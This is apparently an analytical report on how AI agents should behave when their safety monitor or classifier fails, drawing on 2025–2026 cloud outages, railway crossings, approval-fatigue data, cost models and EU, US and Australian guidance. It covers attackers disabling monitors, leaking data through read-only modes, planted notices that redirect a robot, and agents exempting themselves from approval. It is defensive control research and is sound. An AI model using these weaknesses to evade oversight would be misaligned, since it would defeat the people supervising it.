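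Timeouts are roughly independent when each has its own small cause, such as a lost network message. In an outage they all have the same cause, so the second request goes to the same broken monitor. The table shows the effect on an eight-hour job. In both columns, the monitor fails to answer 0.1% of requests over a 30-day month.

| | Timeouts scattered at random | One outage of 43 minutes |
|---|---|---|
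| Chance that the job is interrupted | 51% | 1.2% |
| Chance with one quick retry | 0.07% | 1.2% |
| Length of a typical interruption | Seconds | Up to 43 minutes |
| Other jobs interrupted at the same time | Hardly any | All of them |

The monitor's availability is 99.9% in both columns, so a company can't tell from that figure which kind of failure to expect. Retries remove most of the scattered timeouts, so most of the remaining interruptions affect everyone at once.

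Two large outages in 2025 began in software that checked other systems' requests. The requests had to pass through this software, as an AI agent's requests would have to pass through its monitor, although neither program monitored AI agents.

### The bot detector that stopped Cloudflare

Cloudflare's computers stand between many websites and their visitors. A program called a proxy receives each request and runs security checks before passing it on. One of these checks, Bot Management, uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from an automated program. Website owners can block requests that score as likely automated.

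The model needs a data file listing the traits it should look at. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network, so that the model could keep up with new bots. Cloudflare (2025) explained in its post-mortem of the 18 November 2025 outage that a change to a database's permissions at 11:05 UTC caused duplicate entries in this file. The model normally used about 60 traits, and the proxy had reserved memory for 200, but the new file exceeded that limit. The latest version of the proxy had no code to handle the error, so it crashed and visitors got an error page.

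The first errors reached customers at 11:28. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were working by 17:06. The outage was Cloudflare's first in more than six years to stop most of its core traffic.

The proxy failed closed by accident. Its programmers had assumed that a file made by Cloudflare itself would always be valid, and the proxy crashed when one wasn't. Some customers were still on an older version, which kept running but gave every request a score of zero. This harmed only the websites that used the score to block bots, which turned away many human visitors. But the failure was silent, because a zero looked like a real score.

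Cloudflare's email filter failed open during the same outage. It lost one of its sources of information about senders and kept delivering mail with less accurate spam detection. Cloudflare saw no critical effect on customers.

The outage also disabled some of the tools people needed to respond to it. Customers who weren't already logged in couldn't reach their control panel, because the login page depended on Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for distinguishing people from bots. Cloudflare's own security systems kept staff from tools they needed for the repair, according to *Code Orange* (2025), the plan the company published a month later.

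According to the plan, the proxy should have let traffic through with a default classification. At worst, the bot detector would have lost its most recent adjustments. By spring 2026, Cloudflare had changed its systems to reject an unreadable file and keep using the last good one, which it calls "fail stale". If there is no good file, each product fails open or closed depending on whether a reduced service is better than none. Bot Management fails open. Cloudflare also expected to let customers make this choice for some services.

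If Bot Management had failed open in November, bots that a website normally blocks could have reached it for about three hours. They might have copied articles from a news site or, more seriously, tried stolen passwords at a shop. Keeping the old file avoids most of this because bots don't change much in a few hours. An AI monitor could similarly go back to its last working version, but it could not reuse its last verdict, which was about a different command.

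Failing open would have been harder to defend in Cloudflare's next outage. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare stopped serving 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. The trigger was a change meant to protect customers from a newly discovered weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. If the protection had switched itself off, the websites would have stayed up, but attackers might have used the weakness.

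### A blank field in Google's policy checker

Google Cloud rents out computing and storage. A program called Service Control checks that each request to its services is authorized, follows the customer's policies and stays within the customer's quota, or usage limit. Ventrata's status page *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's full report on the outage of 12 June 2025, which disrupted Ventrata's checkout and payments.

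Google had added a new quota check to Service Control on 29 May. It released the code region by region, which normally helps catch faults early, but the faulty part ran only when a policy called for it, and no policy did yet. On 12 June a policy with blank fields entered the database. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control tried to read the blank fields and crashed in every region, then restarted and crashed again.

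Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had switched off the new check everywhere within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In the large us-central-1 region, the restarting programs all read from the same database at once and overloaded it, so recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google Cloud's *All incidents reported for Identity and Access Management* lists the incident as lasting 2 hours and 54 minutes for the service that manages access rights.

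Programs can avoid such a rush by waiting a random and increasing time before each retry, and AI agents would need to do the same. In the eight-hour job above, an agent asks for a review every 40 seconds, so 10,000 agents send about 250 requests a second. If all of them retry once a second during an outage, the monitor has to restart under 40 times its normal load. Waymo's queue of requests in the San Francisco blackout came from a similar surge.

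CRN's *Cloudflare Blames Google Cloud For Mass Services Outages* reported that the affected products included Google's databases, storage and AI platform. Google took about an hour to post its first notice because the outage had also disabled its status page. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost it too, so they had no signal that anything was wrong.

The failure then spread to other companies, including Cloudflare, whose storage service relied partly on an outside cloud provider. Cloudflare had an outage of 2 hours and 28 minutes the same day (Cloudflare, 2025). Its login service, Access, failed closed and refused everybody who had to prove their identity, according to Cloudflare's *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* (2025). Cloudflare instead gave up some of Turnstile's protection by using a kill switch, which created a risk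 that somebody could reuse the same proof of being human, according to a copy of the incident summary on Digitpatrox.

Google promised to separate Service Control's functions and make them fail open, so that requests still go through when a check breaks. This seems right for quotas. Some customers would have exceeded their allowance for an hour or two, and Google could presumably have dealt with that afterwards. But if the authorization check failed open, strangers might read a customer's files. Google did not distinguish between the two checks in its promise, although separating the functions would at least let it treat them differently.

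### Why spare copies failed together

Google had a copy of Service Control in each region, which should have limited an ordinary crash to one region. But the copies shared their policy data, so one bad entry crashed them all.

A power failure at a British data centre in October 2026 had a similar cause. According to Google Cloud (2026), the site had two electricity feeds, and staff had disconnected one for repairs when an underground cable fault cut off the other. The backup generators did not start because both of their controllers, one of them a spare, detected voltage on the disconnected feed. The controllers ran identical software and read the same sensors, which were on the wrong side of the open switch. The batteries ran out within minutes. Customers' work then moved to neighbouring sites and overloaded them, and the main disruption lasted just over six hours.

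A backup monitor is therefore of limited use if it shares the main monitor's data or is too small to take over all the main monitor's work. Cloudflare now runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers and releases most settings in stages, starting with a small share of traffic. A bad file should then stop only a few customers before the system withdraws it. Staged release also delays new defences for everyone else, and Cloudflare originally sent its bot files to everyone at once because attackers change tactics quickly.

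### A safety filter for every Gemini model

On 27 February 2026, a safety filtering service shared by all of Google's Gemini models lost capacity when it received certain requests after a change to its settings. Customers of every Gemini model on Google's Vertex AI platform got more errors than usual for 1 hour and 58 minutes. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Gemini API customers experienced increased error rates* (2026) lists other products that stopped working properly because they relied on Gemini, including the AI agent that answers Google Cloud's support questions.

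Google restored the old settings, added capacity, and promised stricter checks on new settings and better alerts. It did not list letting requests through unfiltered as a remedy, though Microsoft's content filter does this when it fails. For two hours, Google's customers got errors even for requests that no filter would have refused.

### A barrier that stayed down too long

A safeguard that stops people without good reason can also teach them to ignore it. Railways know this problem from level crossings.

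At Athelney in Somerset, automatic barriers close half of the road on each side, so a car already on the crossing can get out, but a driver can also steer around them. A train at full speed normally arrives 29 seconds after the warning lights come on. Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Fatal accident at Athelney level crossing, near Taunton, Somerset, 21 March 2013* (2014) describes a morning when the barriers came down much too early. An engineering vehicle had earlier run over a trackside switch in the wrong direction, and the equipment stored the signal from that switch. As a result, the crossing closed as soon as the signaller cleared a train to approach, and the warning lasted between 75 and 103 seconds before the train arrived.

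A man on his way to work stopped at a level crossing barrier, waited up to 90 seconds and then drove around it. A train hit his car at nearly 100 mph and killed him. Investigators thought he might have believed the crossing had failed or the train was late. The coroner's *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (Rose, 2014) records a jury's finding that the long closure and his wish to get to work on time had probably influenced him. The crossing had a telephone for calling the signaller, but no sign telling waiting drivers they could use it.

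In this case the warning was genuine and the train was late. About 15 minutes earlier, the same crossing had a false activation, which is a warning with no train coming. It closed for several minutes, and according to Rose a cyclist crossed with the barrier down.

We can't tell from one death how often drivers behave this way. For *Assessment of Warning Time Needs at Railroad-Highway Grade Crossings*, Richards and Heathington (1990) observed more than 3,500 motorists in Tennessee as trains approached. Many more of them took risks when the warning lasted longer than 30 to 40 seconds.

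The Federal Railroad Administration's *Effects of Active Warning Reliability on Motorist Compliance at Highway-Railroad Grade Crossings* (2009) summarizes two experiments on false activations. In one, participants looked at pictures of crossings, decided whether to stop, and then learned whether a train had been coming. The researchers varied the share of warnings that were genuine, and participants obeyed less often as it fell. Participants in a driving simulator also tended to keep going, but the researchers had offered rewards for finishing quickly. The researchers could not determine how reliable a warning has to be for most people to obey it.

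The same measure, the share of stops that have a good reason, also applies to an AI monitor. Suppose a monitor rightly refuses 7 of 720 actions and another 0.1% time out. About nine in ten of its stops are justified. During an outage it holds all 720 actions, and only about one stop in a hundred is justified. Users who see the same message in both situations have good reason to stop trusting it. Claude Code shows separate messages for a refusal and a missing verdict, which should reduce this problem.

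American railroads have to treat false activations as a safety matter. A federal rule published on FindLaw requires a railroad that receives a credible report of a false activation to promptly tell train crews and the police.

### Approving without reading

People who cannot wait for a safeguard may find a way around it. After Cloudflare's November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected companies to ask themselves about whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved services, and whether anyone had set up a new connection "just for now" and had a plan to remove it. These questions don't show that any company did so, but a temporary bypass that nobody removes would outlast the outage.

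Software users also bypass safeguards that interrupt them too often. In 2026 Anthropic found that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the prompt-skipping mode.

The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because most of the commands were probably harmless, so approving them was correct. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 99% of the 720 actions in its count, so a high approval rate can occur without boredom. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, so they evidently read some of its requests. The comparison with level crossings is limited, because a driver who gets it wrong may die, and because a lowered barrier means that a train is coming, while a permission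 prompt is only a question.

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is more informative. The testers refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Part of the drop could be due to which testers got that far, since people who click quickly see more prompts. Even so, a system that asked its users to approve commands during an outage would send them a long run of prompts, nearly all harmless, and the testers refused the smallest share of dangerous commands after such a run.

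### Attacks on the monitor

Failing closed can also help an attacker who only wants to cause disruption. Anyone who can make a shared monitor fail can stop every system that depends on it, without breaking into any of them. A bad setting and certain requests reduced the capacity of Google's safety filter, with no reported attack. It can also be hard to tell an attack from an accident. In November, Cloudflare's staff at first suspected an attack, partly because their status page, which ran on another company's equipment, happened to fail at the same time.

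A company can limit the damage by giving each customer a separate share of the monitor's capacity. If one customer's requests overload their share, only that customer's service stops.

If the systems failed open, an attacker could still disable the monitor and might gain more by doing so, because this would remove the monitor's protection instead of only causing a delay. When the monitor protects something important, losing that protection is usually worse than the delay.

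Failing closed also makes faults visible, which is why Hadaway valued fuses that blew. He contrasted them with electrical faults that came and went as the circuits changed. Maintenance staff tended to assume such a fault had cleared itself and was not worth pursuing.

The two outages of 2025 fit this rather well. Google's policy checker crashed everywhere and stayed down, and engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes. Cloudflare's database sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one, so at first the network kept recovering and failing again. Staff took more than two hours to become confident that the file was the cause.

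A monitor that fails open may attract even less attention, because nobody is waiting for it to be repaired. An alarm can make up for that if somebody responds, but the Washington Metro received thousands of track circuit alarms a week and still missed a critical fault.

A weakness in Hadaway's argument is that a visible outage makes people want to prevent the next one, and the easiest way may be to weaken the safeguard. After their outages, Google and Cloudflare both decided to let more requests through when a check itself fails. That is reasonable for quotas and bot scores, but an AI company under the same pressure might make the same change to a monitor that blocks destructive commands.

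## How should the default be chosen for a particular AI system?

A company is better off choosing its default in advance, because it will be tempted to loosen it just after an outage and to tighten it just after an accident. It should weigh the damage the agent could do without its monitor against what would be lost by restricting it. Not everyone thinks this comparison is needed. Some would always fail closed, some would fail open wherever the check is secondary, and others would fall back in steps according to what each action could damage.

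### Three positions on a missing verdict

The case for always failing closed is easiest to see with payments. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for deciding whether a company's AI agents are ready for use, gives the example of a finance agent that prepares a $75,000 payment and must not send it without the required approval. Checking the log afterwards could reveal that nobody had approved the payment, but the money would already be gone. When authority or evidence is missing, Sure wants the system to fail closed, pass the matter to a person, or narrow the action.

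If the system fails closed, the company also doesn't have to estimate how likely an accident is, and an attacker who disables the monitor gains only a delay. But failing closed can do far more harm than delaying a payment by an hour usually does. In another of Sure's examples, an IT agent finds a fix for a fault but may not restart the production system until checks on the change have passed. If that system is already down, every minute without a verdict prolongs the customers' outage.

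After the outages of 2025, Google and Cloudflare chose to let some of their checks fail open. Their argument works best when the check protects something minor, such as a quota, or when another safeguard covers the same harm. NIST, the American standards agency, allows something similar for audit logs in its security catalogue. According to STIGViewer's *Response to Audit Logging Process Failures*, which reproduces the text, an organisation whose logging fails may shut the system down, overwrite its oldest records, or stop producing records. An organisation that stops producing records and carries on working has failed open. This is easier to accept for a log than for a gate, because a log only records an agent's actions and doesn't block them.

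Companies can easily misjudge which checks are secondary, as the railway did with the Automatic Warning System (AWS) before the Southall collision. Another safeguard justifies failing open only if it can prevent the same harm by itself and someone has confirmed that it is working. For example, a server that blocks the deletion of shared branches makes a coding agent's classifier secondary for those deletions, but it does not stop the agent from emailing a file of passwords.

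The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with allied cyber security agencies, supports falling back in steps. It recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to human reviewers, but also that they keep some functions when others fail. The two recommendations are compatible if a missing verdict from the monitor stops only the actions that needed one. The guidance also advises operators to sort actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards to match.

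A supporter of failing closed could answer that every extra mode adds something to get wrong. Suppose a company's read-only mode lets an agent read customer records and open web pages. The agent changes nothing, but it can still leak a record by putting it in a web address it requests. A safe read-only mode therefore also has to block outgoing traffic, and somebody has to test that it does. A small company with nobody to do this work may be better off with a plain refusal.

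Falling back in steps still seems the best of the three options for an agent with both harmless and dangerous actions, provided the operating system or a server enforces the limits. If all of an agent's actions are dangerous, this approach amounts to failing closed.

### A rule for comparing the costs

A company should restrict its agent when pL is greater than C. Here p is the chance that, during the monitor's outage, the agent causes a harm the monitor would have stopped, and L is the size of that harm. C is the total loss from restricting the agent, including lost work, any damage caused by stopping it, and any risk that remains once it is restricted.

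Suppose a monitor fails for an hour while an agent is updating a company's customer records. In this invented example, the chance of a serious accident in that hour is 1 in 10,000 and the loss would be $1 million, so letting the agent continue has an expected cost of $100. Stopping it costs $300 in lost work. Read-only mode costs only $60 in lost work, because the agent can still read and plan, and it reduces the expected cost of an accident to $1.

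Now suppose an attacker caused the outage in order to misuse the agent. The chance of a serious loss rises to 1 in 100, and the remaining risk in read-only mode rises in proportion, to $100.

| Response for one hour | Lost work | Expected harm, ordinary fault | Total, ordinary fault | Expected harm, attack | Total, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | $0 | $100 | $100 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
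| Read-only | $60 | $1 | $61 | $100 | $160 |
| Stop | $300 | $0 | $300 | $0 | $300 |

In the ordinary fault, a company that could only continue or stop would do better to continue. If it can also restrict the agent to a read-only mode, it would do better to do that, because it removes 99% of the risk while losing a fifth as much as it would by stopping. Much of the disagreement over whether systems should fail open or fail closed may therefore come from systems that have no option in between.

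Read-only mode is also, narrowly, the cheapest response to the attack. It costs less than stopping the agent as long as it removes at least 97.6% of the risk. An attacker who knows about the mode will look for harm that it still permits, such as leaking records, so it could well remove less. If the company has any doubt that the mode removes enough risk, it should stop the agent.

### Why the monitor's failure changes p

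In this rule, p is the chance of harm given that the monitor has failed, which may be much higher than the chance in an ordinary hour. The failure can itself be evidence of danger, just as an unexplained red signal triggered by a track circuit may mean a broken rail. An attacker may have disabled the monitor, the agent's own actions may have overloaded it, or the fault that stopped it may also have damaged the data the agent is using.

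Usually nobody can tell the cause in the first minute of an outage, so the company has to average over the possible causes. If 1% of outages are attacks like the one above and the rest are ordinary faults, p is about 2 in 10,000, and continuing has an expected cost of $199, compared with $100 if all outages were ordinary faults. Once attacks make up more than about 2% of outages, even a full stop is cheaper than continuing. An average over ordinary working hours would leave out these attacks.

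The default can also change p, because failing open gives a thief a reason to disable the monitor. A company whose system fails closed therefore can't assume that it would suffer the same number of attacks if the system failed open.

### What the rule cannot handle

A company will seldom know p. The eight-hour job in the previous section needs 90 reviews an hour, and at the refusal rate in OpenAI's count, the reviewer would refuse about 0.9 an hour. If p is 1 in 10,000, about one refusal in 8,750 prevents a million-dollar loss.

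If the company examines 1,000 past refusals and finds none that prevented such a loss, the true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from close to zero to 3 in 1,000. At the higher rate, the expected cost of continuing would be about $2,600 an hour.

The company can still make a sensible choice. If read-only mode always removes 99% of the risk, it is the cheapest response for any p between about 1 in 16,500 and 1 in 42. Choosing it when there is no danger wastes $60, while continuing when p is at the top of the plausible range costs about $2,500 more than read-only mode. This difference is a good reason to restrict the agent when the evidence is thin.

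The rule works less well for irreversible losses. It treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 million as equivalent to paying $100, which is reasonable for a large company that faces many such risks. It is a poor guide when the loss would bankrupt the company or kill someone. For actions that risk such losses, a company can require a working monitor whatever the delay costs. Stopping can also do irreversible harm, for instance if a stationary robotaxi blocks a fire engine, so the company has to specify which actions the requirement covers.

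The rule also does not specify whose losses to count. The company loses work during an outage, but its customers may suffer most of the harm if the agent leaks their records. A company that counts only its own losses will set L too low and choose to fail open too often.

### A ladder of modes

An agent's fallback can have several modes, each suited to a different length or cause of outage.

| Mode | What the agent can do | Main weakness |
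|---|---|---|
| Grace period | Wait briefly while the system retries the monitor | Dangerous if unchecked actions run in the meantime |
| Read-only | Read and plan, with no changes and no outgoing traffic | Little use for a job that consists of changes |
| Human approval | Take single actions that an authorised person has approved | People approve carelessly when requests are frequent |
| Rollback | Run a script, reviewed beforehand, that restores an earlier state | Cannot recall an email or a payment |
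| Full stop | Nothing | May leave a job half finished |

NIST's catalogue has a shorter list of fallback options for failed audit logging. CSF Tools' *AU-5* reproduces an optional measure under which the organisation chooses a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a degraded mode with limited functions. The measure does not apply if another means of logging is available, so a system with a working backup can continue as normal.

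A company can set the length of the grace period by comparing the extra risk with the cost of switching modes. Suppose switching to read-only mode costs $5 in interrupted work. In the ordinary outage, continuing costs $39 an hour more than read-only mode, so the extra risk takes nearly eight minutes to reach $5, but during the attack it takes less than two seconds. Since the system cannot tell these outages apart at first, it should hold back dangerous actions during the grace period. A German train can safely run for 40 seconds without a message partly because its last authority still limits how far it can go, and few agents have such a limit.

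Human approval works only for a few actions at a time. A person who needs 30 seconds to consider each request can handle 120 an hour, which is enough for one agent that needs 90 reviews an hour but not for two. People who hurry may do no better than Anthropic's testers, who let most of the dangerous commands through. The company should reserve approval for urgent work, such as restarting a failed system, and let everything else wait. The Australian Signals Directorate says that designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decided this could exempt itself.

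Rollback can mean restoring the data that an agent has changed, as the fixed script in the database example does. It can also mean returning the agent itself to an earlier version known to behave well, and the Directorate's guidance recommends having a way to do this. Returning to an earlier version helps if an update made the agent unpredictable, but it does not restore a deleted file, and it does not help if the agent was fine and only the monitor crashed.

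Companies need not use every mode or go through them in order. If there are signs of an attack, the system can skip the grace period and stop at once. A system running a database migration that is safe to interrupt can wait in read-only mode until the outage ends.

A weaker model is another possible reduced mode. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a less capable model. A working classifier triggered that switch, but a company could use the same arrangement during a classifier outage, sending every request to the weaker model until the classifier recovered. This would limit the harm an unchecked answer could do, but the answers would be somewhat worse.

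### An emergency set for robots

A robot may need to move to become safe, so refusing every action can leave it in a dangerous position. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) therefore refuses ordinary actions but allows a few emergency ones.

Their design is for robots that take instructions from a language model. Before a job starts, an authorised person digitally signs a "mission", which lists the robot, the actions and objects it may use, the areas it may enter and the time by which it must finish. A gate checks each proposed action against the mission. In one of their examples, a hospital robot has to take medicine to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. If the robot's camera picks up a notice redirecting deliveries to Station 103, the model may change its plan, but the gate blocks the change because the new destination is not in the signed mission. A separate gate checks physical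 safety, and the robot acts only if the action passes both gates.

The gate fails closed for ordinary actions. It refuses them if the mission has expired, the information about the robot's position is out of date, or the program that checks the rules has an error. Chepuri and Srivastava make the gate a compulsory part of the path to the motors so that the controller doesn't carry out the model's raw instruction if the gate crashes.

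The emergency set could include stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. Someone authorises these actions in advance under a separate policy, which states the conditions for each. If the gate failed while the hospital robot was blocking a corridor, the robot could move to a marked bay and call a nurse, but not continue to Station 101. The patient's medicine would be late, and C should include that delay.

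For this to work, the emergency actions need a controller that still runs when the gate does not. The conditions for these actions also need care, since moving to a safe position is wrong if someone is trapped under the robot, as the Cruise accident showed. In one of Chepuri and Srivastava's early tests, the gate wrongly let a robot return to its base because the mission did not include the condition that its battery be low. An attacker could use such a gap to call a robot away from its work with a false emergency.

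During 240 attacks in the main experiment, two language models proposed 109 unauthorized actions, all of which the gate refused. But the gate was working throughout, so the result provides no evidence about the emergency set or about what happens after a crash.

### What law and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to legally requiring a safe fallback. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". The designer still has to decide what that state is, as with the signal engineer's definition of fail-safe. For example, a button that halts an agent halfway through converting a shop's prices would not leave the system in a safe state.

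Article 14 covers a person's decision to intervene, but does not specify what the system should do by itself when a monitor fails. The European Commission's *Article 15* is more relevant because it requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this with redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". This permits a restrictive default but does not require one. The same article requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses, which would be hard to achieve if anyone could free the agent by disabling its monitor.

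Neither article applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the rules for high-risk systems. These amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An ordinary coding agent is probably in neither group.

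American guidance is voluntary for most companies. Under NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, as quoted by The Art of Service, a system's remaining risk should be within the organisation's tolerance, and the system should be able to "fail safely", especially when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. Each organisation sets its own tolerance, so two companies could follow the framework and choose opposite defaults. NIST is also adapting its security catalogue to AI and has proposed separate versions for single agents and groups of agents.

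Australia's rules for its own government are more specific. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, announced on 4 June 2026, states that agencies must design fail-safes such as automatic rollbacks, redundant checks and alerts, and must set minimum requirements for kill switches. It states only that they "should" provide fallbacks for when a call to a tool or another program fails or times out. Many agents reach their monitor through this kind of call, so one of the most likely ways to lose a monitor is covered by a recommendation rather than a requirement.

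In January 2026, Singapore published a framework for companies that use AI agents (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). According to Stephenson Harwood's summary, *Launch of new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the framework recommends introducing agents gradually, with failsafe mechanisms for when they fail or behave unexpectedly.

These documents mostly concern failures of the agent. A company could have an excellent kill switch for a misbehaving agent and still let that agent run unchecked whenever the classifier monitoring it timed out. The American speed limits for trains without PTC are much more exact, but regulators wrote them for one kind of equipment and one kind of danger. A single official limit for all AI agents would have to cover both a homework helper and a robot that carries medicine.

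### Who may lift the restriction

During an outage, somebody will want to finish an urgent job without waiting for the monitor. That person should not decide alone whether to lift the restriction, and the agent should have no part in the decision. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends preventing agents from changing their own privileges, and the Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to make people accountable for their agents' decisions.

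Chepuri and Srivastava match the number of approvals to the risk. An ordinary trip along a public corridor needs one person's approval, while entering a restricted area may need an operator's and a supervisor's. Disabling a safety interlock may need approval from several people in a fixed group. Letting an agent run without its monitor is much like disabling an interlock, so it seems reasonable to require at least two people to approve any irreversible action. They also tie each approval to one action and one version of the mission, and prefer approvals that expire soon, which prevents an override from becoming a permanent bypass unnoticed.

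When a system's agents belong to several companies, no single company may have the authority to choose the default. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian Government, points out that one organisation can control a whole system only if it governs every agent in it. Suppose a retailer's agent orders stock from a supplier's agent and the supplier's monitor fails. The retailer can stop sending orders, but it cannot put the supplier's agent into read-only mode or decide when that agent is fit to resume. The two companies need to agree beforehand on how they will tell each other about an outage and who may declare it over.

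### Testing before a return to service

A monitor that has restarted may still produce wrong results. If the outage lasted only a few seconds and had a known, harmless cause, the system can reasonably lift the restriction by itself after the monitor passes a short test. After a longer or unexplained outage, a person should first find the cause, since an attacker may still have access.

The test can use real commands from before the failure. After Chepuri and Srivastava added the missing battery condition to their robot's mission, they sent the gate the same return-to-base request it had wrongly accepted, and the gate rejected it. Sure also recommends replaying past actions, including under changed conditions, to see whether the verdict changes when it should.

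The replayed commands should include harmless ones, because a monitor that refused everything would pass a test of only dangerous ones. Even if a classifier again refuses all 50 dangerous commands it refused before the outage, it could still now allow about 6% of such commands.

A monitor that stores past decisions needs a further check. Chepuri and Srivastava's gate keeps a register of missions that have ended, so that nobody can reuse them. Suppose the hospital robot delivers its medicine at 14:10, the gate crashes at 14:15, and a technician restores it from a copy made at 14:00. The register now lists the delivery as unfinished, and the gate could accept the same mission again until it expires at 14:30. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest storing the register where a crash cannot undo it, or comparing it with a trusted record kept elsewhere.

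Commands that the system held back during the outage may also be out of date. A coding agent might have asked to delete a branch that a colleague has since started using again. It is safer to discard the held commands, then have the agent check the current files and make new requests, than to release the old commands all at once.

The company can then return the agent's permissions in stages, starting with those for changes that are easy to undo. This follows the Australian Signals Directorate's advice to widen agents' autonomy gradually when introducing them, and to use continuous evaluation to decide when to extend or withdraw it. Staff should also review whatever the agent did under human approval or an override while the monitor was down, since the monitor never checked those actions.
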